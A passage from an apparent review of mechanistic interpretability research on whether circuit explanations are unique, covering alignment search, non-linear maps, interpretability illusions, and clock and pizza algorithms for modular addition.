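Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't settle which of the thousands to choose, because length depends on which operations we treat as basic. If AND, OR and NOT each count as one gate, the OR formula takes five gates and the AND formula takes four. If the basic gates are OR and "*a* but not *b*", the OR formula takes three and the AND formula takes four, because an ordinary AND then needs two gates. The weights give no reason to prefer either set of gates. *Paper Spotlight* suggests that people prefer explanations made from building blocks they already know and can reuse. That seems right, but it is a fact about people rather than about the network.

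Even if we agree on how to measure length, the shortest description that fits may not be the program that is running. Insertion sort and selection sort are about equally short, and measuring them more carefully wouldn't tell us which one the computer was running. Simplicity may still be a sensible tie-breaker when two explanations make the same predictions and one is easier to use, but it is much weaker as evidence about mechanism.

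Another option is to make the networks simpler. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* tried training methods that encourage sparsity, including one that penalises large weights. These methods correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

Stricter tests look more promising for choosing between circuits. *comparing across possible worlds*, one of a series of posts on the same problem, reports that interventions can help show which of several subcircuits is the best explanation. Interventions cannot help choose between the OR and AND formulas, because both predict the same output wherever both apply.

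Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a more optimistic view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined quantity. Both claims could be true even if explanations aren't unique. The OR and AND formulas, for example, each have a well-defined fit, and the two fits are equal.

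### Do tiny networks mislead?

XOR has four inputs and a language model has practically unlimited ones, so tests on a language model could in principle rule out far more explanations. But a language model also has far more components from which to build rival explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the number of components matters more. Suppose that, near a given input, each connection adds a fixed amount to the score of the right answer. If four connections contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4, those worth 1 and 4 give the same total as those worth 2 and 3, although the two pairs share no connections. As connections are added, the number of possible subsets grows exponentially and such coincidences become unavoidable. If the right answer leads by some margin, the totals don't have to be equal. The paper proves that under these conditions there are several faithful circuits with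 little overlap. "Faithful" here means that a circuit's outputs match the model's, and the proof assumes that contributions add up, at least near the given input.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for this directly in three language models with one to two billion parameters, using two-step questions such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and overwrote their values with those they had when the model was given only the first step ("Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France", to "Paris" in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

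A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Changing the model's preferred answer usually took only a handful of neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Yavuz found such pairs in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was larger. The cutoff between the two groups was chosen after looking at part of the data, so this comparison is exploratory, but the result is what we would expect if larger preferences are harder to overturn.

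The two subsets are better counted as parts of one mechanism than as two mechanisms, because a model that simply summed the effects explained most of the variation between subsets (R² between 0.84 and 0.90). If a dozen neurons each push the output towards "France" and half of them are enough, different halves are still parts of the same mechanism. Yavuz's results do show that a group of neurons isn't necessarily indispensable just because overwriting it changes the answer.

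Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about whole circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a simple copying task in which the model should continue "A B C D ... A B C" with "D". They ran ACDC on several bands of token frequency, from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits looked different across bands, but connections that ACDC had found for only one band also improved performance on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal values between bands also worked.

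Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, then deleted components to confirm that the two rules used different parts of the network. These circuits differed in function as well as structure. The check makes the result on copying more convincing, though the method does not test for differences between token positions or inside a component.

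The reply that tiny networks mislead is partly right, because a count of circuits can greatly exaggerate the number of mechanisms, though this is probably true in large networks too. But non-uniqueness is not limited to tiny networks, and Makou and colleagues' finding does not settle what the circuits compute. Even if all 75 circuits do the same thing, we still have to decide what that is, which can be ambiguous even for a single circuit, since the one in the hand-built XOR network had two formulas.

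### Is prediction enough?

The most common defence of non-unique explanations is pragmatic. Méloux and colleagues accept that we may not need a unique explanation to predict or control a network, and regard non-uniqueness as a problem only if the aim is understanding. *Paper Spotlight* adds that one of many explanations can still reveal that a network has learned the wrong lesson, such as a hiring system that relies on an antisocial shortcut.

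For the hand-built network, this defence works well. Suppose an engineer proposes to turn it from XOR into OR by holding *h*₃ at 0. Under the OR formula, the two intermediate values become *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the last gate returns *x*₁ OR *x*₂. Under the AND formula, NAND is now always true, so only the OR matters. The OR's value reaches 2 when both inputs are on, but that still counts as true at the output neuron. Both formulas lead the engineer to the same correct prediction, so arguing about which is the real one would be a waste of time.

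The defence works only if someone has checked the kind of prediction that people will later make. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. So the neurons don't seem to carry the model's knowledge of capitals, although the zeroing results alone could suggest that they do. An engineer who can reliably weaken the answers by zeroing these neurons still couldn't change "Paris" to "Stockholm" by swapping their activations.

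Sometimes people need the explanation itself. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same explanation. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings, on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a standard statement. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a statement, 41% attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and 28% to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time.

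Mahale presents this as an answer to Makou and colleagues, because the circuits were almost unrelated in function as well as structure. But Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, while Mahale varied the method, including the definition of a good circuit. About half of Mahale's surviving analyses used a metric called comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does. Removing a circuit can do damage even if the circuit can't do the task alone. A third of the circuits also had only 10 of the 32,491 connections, so it is hardly surprising that they differed.

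In a fairer comparison, with circuits of the same size and statements that specified only whether the behaviour was in the early, middle or late layers, two analyses still disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. This result comes from one model and one task, but such disagreement is a serious problem for a regulator. Someone reading the filed document has only the statement, and the analyst's choice of settings may have determined it. An engineer, by contrast, can test a prediction and discard the explanation if it fails.

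## The equality task and the freedom to choose an alignment

The hand-built XOR network fits two formulas partly because its alignment map can combine neurons instead of assigning each variable its own neuron. Researchers have good reasons to allow such combinations, but every extra freedom makes it easier for a false claim to pass the test. The best-studied example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to test relational reasoning. The input is four items, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the answer is true if the pairs (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*) are both equal or both unequal. For example, AABB and ABCD give true, and AABC gives false.

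The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z*, and then checks whether they agree. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that solved the task perfectly and asked whether it computes these two values on the way to its answer.

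### Learning a rotation

Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), is easiest to understand from a network they built by hand to compute AND. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and rotates the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20°. The hidden values are *h*₁ = *x*₁ cos 20° − *x*₂ sin 20° and *h*₂ = *x*₁ sin 20° + *x*₂ cos 20°. The output is true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for (1,1).

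Suppose we claim that *h*₁ holds the first input and *h*₂ the second. The base (0,1) has hidden values (−0.34, 0.94) and the source (1,1) has (0.60, 1.28). If the claim were right, copying *h*₁ from the source into the base would have the same effect as setting both inputs to 1, and the network would output true. But the copy gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, and the network outputs false. This is one of two failures among the 32 possible swaps, so the wrong map still has an IIA of 94%.

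If we rotate the hidden values back by 20°, they become the original inputs, (0,1) and (1,1). Replacing the first coordinate of (0,1) with that of (1,1) gives (1,1). Rotating this forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs true. Every other swap works too, so the network holds the two variables along axes rotated 20° from the ones we first chose.

In a trained network nobody knows the right angle, so DAS learns it:

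1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each variable gets.
2. The network processes a base input and one or more source inputs. DAS multiplies the layer's activations in each run by the same orthogonal matrix **R**, which is a rotation in many dimensions, possibly with a reflection.
3. In the rotated base activations, DAS overwrites one variable's dimensions with those from a source and leaves the rest alone.
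4. It multiplies the result by **R**⁻¹ to get ordinary activations again, and the network finishes its computation.
5. The researcher makes the same swap in the claimed algorithm. Gradient descent then adjusts **R** to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

The IIA on new pairs of inputs then measures the match. This method reverses interchange intervention training by training the map instead of the network. The researcher has to find the number of dimensions in the first step by trial and error, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

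For the equality network, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation with an IIA of 100%. They also got 100% when they tested the claim that a language model computes whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". That model classifies whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. But the subspace they found consisted of two parts, one for the identity of each word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the claim passes the test even if the subspace doesn't encode the relation. Replacing the whole list hid the difference between the sorting programs in a similar way. They found no such decomposition in the equality network and concluded that it does implement the natural algorithm.

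### Why a flexible enough map always succeeds

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. "Perfectly" here covers all interventions whose values come from real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

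- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer retains all the information in the input.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
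- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They also found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to their equality network.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. In a simplified version, we number all the inputs. Each input produces different activations, so the map can translate them into coordinates that each contain the input's number. Input 17 becomes (17, 17, 17), with one coordinate for "*w* = *x*", one for "*y* = *z*" and one spare. To read a variable, we look up the input whose number is in its coordinate and calculate the variable's value from that input. Internal values therefore match for any algorithm.

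Now we replace the first coordinate with the one from input 42. No real input has the coordinates (42, 17, 17), so we can still choose which activations they stand for. If input 42 has an equal first pair and input 17 has an equal second pair, the algorithm's answer is true, so we choose activations that make the network output true. We do the same for every other mixture. There are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many suitable activations, so each mixture can have its own.

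In effect, the map calculates the algorithm's answer, and the network only has to be able to output it. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem covers every algorithm that gives right answers, and only those, which are the ones a trace match is supposed to tell apart.

### Scores with simple and complex maps

A map may exist in theory but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The first assigned whole neurons to variables, the second was a rotation, and the third was a non-linear map made from a reversible neural network whose size they could vary. They tested these maps on a network with three layers of 16 neurons that performs the equality task, and on Pythia language models that complete a sentence with one of two names. For the name task, the claimed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names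 appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

| Task and network | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a non-linear map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equality, trained | Much lower in the third layer than before it | Near 100% in every layer |
| Equality, untrained | Lower than after training | Over 80% in the first layer |
| Names, trained (410 million parameters) | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Names, untrained (same size) | Well short of a match | Near 100% |
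| Names, trained, tested on new names | Fairly high | 100% |
| Names, untrained, tested on new names | No alignment found | No alignment found |

The equality scores are for the natural algorithm, and assigning whole neurons generally did worst on it. The rotation's scores alone might suggest that the network computes the two equalities early and has merged them by the third layer, but the non-linear map's scores show no sign of this.

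The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. A network that gets the answers wrong can still score 100%, because IIA is measured only on runs with a swap. A swap creates new mixtures of coordinates, and a flexible map can send these to whatever activations give the right answer. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network makes its usual mistakes. The two smallest Pythia models never learn the names task, yet non-linear maps aligned them perfectly before training and somewhat less well afterwards.

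The learned maps did not achieve everything the theorem proves possible. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies *w* and then computes the answer in one step, and all three kinds of map scored about 50% on it. The non-linear map exceeded 99% on its training data when trained on 1,000 examples, but didn't get above 55% when trained on 1.28 million. It was probably too small to express the lookup table used in the proof.

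Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew which algorithm each network had been trained to use. If *a*, *b* and *c* each record whether a pair of items is equal, then (*a* AND *b*) OR (*b* AND *c*) always has the same value as *b* AND (*a* OR *c*). The first formula computes two ANDs on the way, and the second computes *b* and an OR. Using interchange intervention training, the researchers trained one network to carry the first formula's variables in its second layer, and another to carry the second formula's. With a rotation, each network scored about 100% on its own formula. The first scored about 75% on the other formula, and the second about 65%. With the non-linear map, these differences almost disappeared, so only the rotation identified the right algorithm in each network.

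### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Rotations can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that swapping a subspace sometimes changes a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the intended feature.

A network with three hidden neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose it copies its input *x* into *h*₁ and *h*₃, keeps *h*₂ at 0, and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so *x* reaches the output only through *h*₃. The position along the direction in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ increase equally still tracks *x* on real inputs, because *h*₁ does. If we copy that position from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5, as it would if the direction carried *x* to the output. The same happens for any pair of inputs, so the direction's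 IIA is 100%. But the swap changes the output only by making *h*₂ nonzero, and *h*₂ is 0 on every real input.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied to Makelov and colleagues that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a subspace (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers). According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the exchange, the reply also makes the illusions depend on the definition of causality. That point is partly fair. If "causes the output" means only that changing the direction changes the output, the direction in the example does cause it. But a mechanistic claim is normally about how a network computes its answers when nobody is intervening, and on that question Makelov and colleagues seem to be right. In the example, we could check this by resetting *h*₂ to 0 after the swap, which returns the output to 1. In a language model, researchers would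 first have to find the dormant part, which could be any direction among thousands.

More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond a few odd cases. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes "parasite features", which link causally unrelated features to imitate the claimed variable. The paper gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps find them and confirms in experiments that some do. More expressive maps increase the risk. With one such map, the gender of a sentence's subject can appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Finding a parasite feature doesn't prove that the claimed variable is absent, because the network may store it in a non-linear form.

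### An abstraction that fails on a new input

The blog post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a failure that doesn't depend on a learned map. A program takes two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂. It copies *X*₁ to an intermediate variable *X*₃, and *X*₃ to the output, so *X*₂ has no effect on the output. We test the program only on (0,0) and (1,1).

The claimed algorithm copies its single input to an intermediate variable and then to the output. Suppose the alignment map matches the algorithm's input with *X*₂, the wrong program input, and its intermediate variable with *X*₃. All the values agree on both test inputs. Interventions also agree, since setting *X*₃ to 0 or 1 has the same effect on the output as setting the intermediate variable to that value. The abstraction is therefore exact, but on the new input (1,0), the algorithm predicts 0 and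 the program outputs 1.

One commenter proposed that explanations should come with conditions, in this case that *X*₁ = *X*₂. The post's author answered that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good one, since it still identifies the wrong input as the cause. The author's answer seems right if the claim is about mechanism. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states a related point formally, that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

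The author goes further and suspects that causal abstraction is fundamentally limited as a way to understand mechanisms. That may be too pessimistic, since a single test on (1,0) exposes the error. Knowing which test to run is harder, because many features of ordinary text always occur together, as *X*₁ and *X*₂ do here. Causal scrubbing has the same weakness.

### Which remedies help?

The obvious remedy is to keep the map simple. A rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers, and Sutter and colleagues fitted theirs to 1.28 million swaps, so it could not memorize each answer. The experiment with the two formulas suggests that this limit can be enough to expose a false claim.

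Sun and Toneva restrict the map further in their 2026 work on comparing networks. They define a representation using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, which should stop a map from exploiting tiny differences between activations. The lookup table in the proof depends on such differences. In the third layer of Sutter and colleagues' equality network, the closest inputs with the same values for both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values. A lookup table has to distinguish inputs even when they have the same values, while the natural algorithm only has to distinguish inputs with different values.

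A linear map misses anything the network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such storage. In the third layer of the equality network, the rotation's score falls but the non-linear map's doesn't. This could be because the network has re-encoded the two equalities non-linearly, or because the non-linear map is computing them itself. *Parasite Features* recommends more expressive maps where simple ones fail, despite the risk it documents. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear.

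Another option is to allow complex maps but count their complexity against the claim. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, and even before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The size of the smallest map that works therefore provides information that the best score doesn't. But nobody knows how much more accurate a map should be to justify an extra layer. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never resolved the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to extract information from activations. A map's complexity also depends on what we build it from, just as the length of the XOR formulas depended on the choice of gates.

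With a control model, the researcher gives the same kind of map to both networks and compares the scores, so there is no need to weigh a map's complexity against its score. On the names task, the non-linear map scores about 100% with or without training, so its score on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The rotation scores higher on the trained model than on the untrained one, which is some evidence that training did. But Sutter and colleagues report that a linear map's IIA sometimes exceeds the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can partly learn the task too. An untrained control also can't show which algorithm training produced. A network trained to run a rival algorithm, as with the two formulas, is a better control for that. Building one is much harder for a language model than for a small MLP.

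Testing the maps on unfamiliar names distinguished the trained model from the untrained one most clearly. New sentences alone were not enough, because maps for untrained Pythia models scored nearly 100% on them as long as the names were familiar. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model, while the non-linear map stayed at 100% on the trained one. Most likely, the map for the untrained model had learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained model could rely on something the model computes for any name. The experiment used one model size and one layer, so it needs repeating on others.

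Passing such a test still doesn't make an explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues tested networks on all four possible inputs and still found many perfect mappings. When untested inputs remain, researchers should choose new ones based on the claim. For example, a claim about the order of two names should hold for any names, and a claim about *X*₂ should hold when *X*₁ is different.

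## Modular addition and group multiplication

For the equality task, researchers learned their alignment maps from data, and a flexible enough map fitted almost anything. For modular addition, they can use the mathematics of the task to choose a map to try. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Researchers can test all 12,769 possible pairs, but they still disagreed about what the networks compute.

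In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs. The network fitted the training pairs early but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues then examined the trained network's weights to find out how it adds.

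### Addition as rotation

In their account, the network places the numbers around a circle, so that adding a number means rotating by an angle. It maps the number *a* to the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The network uses five circles at once, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input token into a vector, supplies cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*.
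2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the coordinates of the sum: cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the last weights compute cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*.
4. The network adds up these cosines over the five circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

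Adding 113 to a number turns it through *k* full circles, so reducing the sum modulo 113 needs no separate step. Each cosine is 1 when *c* is the right answer and smaller otherwise, but on a single circle a wrong answer can score almost as high. At *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, that answer totals only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

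### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues wrote the network's weights as sums of waves, which is possible for any list of numbers indexed from 0 to 112. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding had noticeable weight at only six, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the MLP to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole matrix.

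These weights read ten directions in the MLP's activations, and the claimed algorithm predicts what each should hold. For example, one direction should hold a multiple of cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* at *k* = 14. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6, close to the equal and opposite values the formula requires. Across the ten directions, the predicted functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

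Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with the corresponding formulas, which approximate each neuron by a simple combination of waves at a single frequency. This raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made performance substantially worse, while removing everything except these five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

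This is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, because the predicted waves appear in the weights and activations, and the network depends on them. But the explanation does not describe the network exactly. If deleting everything outside the explanation improves performance, the network is also doing something the explanation omits, perhaps left over from what it memorised earlier.

The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss without those frequencies rose while the ordinary training loss stayed flat. The network was switching from memorised answers to rotation, and comparing outputs on the training pairs would have missed the change.

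### The clock and the pizza

A network that places numbers on a circle can add them by a different method from the angle addition that Nanda and colleagues describe. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called angle addition the clock and found a second method, the pizza, in similar networks. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles.

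To compute the clock's output, cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), the network has to multiply coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*. According to Zhong and colleagues, attention makes this possible because it can multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. With constant attention, the easy operation is to average the two points.

The average of (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and (cos *wb*, sin *wb*) is the midpoint between them. By the usual formulas for adding sines and cosines, it equals

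cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The midpoint therefore lies on a line at half the angle of the sum. If the first factor is negative, it lies on the opposite side of the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices, which gave the pizza its name. The network still has to double the angle, and it can do so approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for an MLP: one neuron passes *x* if it is positive, another passes −*x* if that is positive, and the next layer adds them. The resulting score is

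|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For example, on a 12-hour clock with 12 at 0° and 30° for each hour, the clock algorithm computes 10 + 3 from the points (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1). The first coordinate of the sum is 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second is −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50. This point is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

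The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the same two points, which is (0.25, 0.07). It lies at 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 1 o'clock, but the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so the right answer gets a weak score.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score of the right answer | Angle of the midpoint | Pizza score of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
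| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 195° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | None (at the centre) | 0 |

A single pizza fails completely on opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre of the circle. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some are nearly so. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The network also had three weaker circles that worked best on the nearly opposite pairs, and with all six it reached 100%.

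On each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might look like reasonable support for the clock. But the two formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the pizza formula exactly. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is too high for a pure pizza, although they did not compare the two formulas.

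### Two measures for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences into two measurements that do not require anyone to inspect a network by hand.

Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of an answer's score with respect to the embeddings of *a* and *b*, and 1 means the gradients point the same way. A pizza depends only on the midpoint of the two embeddings, so its two gradients are the same. In a clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%. For an ideal clock, the similarity for each pair on a circle is cos *w*(*a* − *b*), which averages about zero over random pairs, so the ordinary network may not be a pure clock.

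Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on *a* − *b*. Zhong and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the scores among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that *a* − *b* accounts for most of the variation, as in a pizza. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity conflict, they use low distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock.

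Both measures use more than the final answers, but neither uses intermediate activations. The two networks give the same answers on all 3,481 pairs, but the scores behind those answers differ. Even so, the measures don't fully test the mechanism. Zhong and colleagues prove that a similar distance factor appears in any symmetric linear combination of the inputs' sines and cosines, so they define the pizza algorithm by its output pattern instead of by a particular circuit. The circuits in their trained networks were more complicated than the example with absolute values.

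Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with settings between constant and ordinary attention. Clocks were more common with more attention, and pizzas in wider networks. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp, with possibly some hybrids. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the threshold for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. In some of the others, the embedded numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later work. Clocks and pizzas therefore cover only a minority of these networks, even though each network learns just one addition table, whereas a language model adds two-digit numbers among many other tasks.

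### One algorithm behind both?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, the hours 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and the hours 1, 5 and 9 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians call these sets cosets, and the only hour in both is 1.

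Since 59 and 113 are prime and have no smaller factors to divide by, McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. For example, neighbouring numbers on Nanda and colleagues' circle with *k* = 14 differ by 8, so 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66 form an approximate coset. In the proposed algorithm, neurons respond to approximate cosets that contain the right answer. Sets from different circles have few numbers in common, so together they identify the right answer.

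The evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, many training settings, and both prime and composite moduli. McCracken and colleagues fitted simple waves to the neurons and found that they could often replace the neurons with these waves without reducing accuracy, although later transformer layers also required waves in *a* + *b*. With the composite modulus 66, the networks favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

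The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained matched this prediction. By their bound, four random frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than 0.4, where each frequency contributes at most 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

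McCracken and colleagues report that neurons in the first MLP layer mostly receive one wave in *a* plus another in *b*, even in transformers with ordinary attention. If attention had already multiplied the coordinates, as in the clock, these neurons should receive waves in *a* + *b*. The finding suggests that the products come mainly from the MLP. But McCracken and colleagues label networks as clocks because they have ordinary attention, so some of their clocks may be closer to Zhong and colleagues' hybrids.

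Because the clock and the pizza share an algorithm, both explanations can be right about a network's broad strategy, just as insertion sort and selection sort both reduce to a model that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one. The shared algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a network needs. But the distinction still matters for predicting which sums a slightly damaged network would get wrong, because a pizza is weakest on nearly opposite numbers. The shared algorithm is also a less specific claim than either explanation, so we should expect more networks to match it.

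### From addition to groups

For modular multiplication, the choice of waves affects which algorithm a network appears to use. Earlier studies found that networks trained on this task seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of the alignment map, which used waves suited to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* indexes the waves by the exponent instead, and finds only a few frequencies and a clock-like algorithm.

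Modular addition and multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime both form groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, where combining with one particular member changes nothing and every member has an inverse. A harder example is *S*₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five items. Combining two members of *S*₅ means doing one rearrangement after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

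In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the rotation account to such groups. They claimed that a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and kind of network but argued for an algorithm based on cosets. In *S*₅, for instance, the 24 rearrangements that move the first item to third place form a coset. A network that can identify which of many such sets contain the answer can work out the answer without multiplying full matrices.

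Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in these networks that both accounts had missed. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described permute a small set of learned vectors. For the main representation of *S*₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The permutations that take one given vector to another form a coset, which helps to explain why two research teams described similar weights so differently.

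Suppose that the inputs are *x* and *y* and the network is scoring a candidate answer *z*. In Wu and colleagues' account, each part of the network computes

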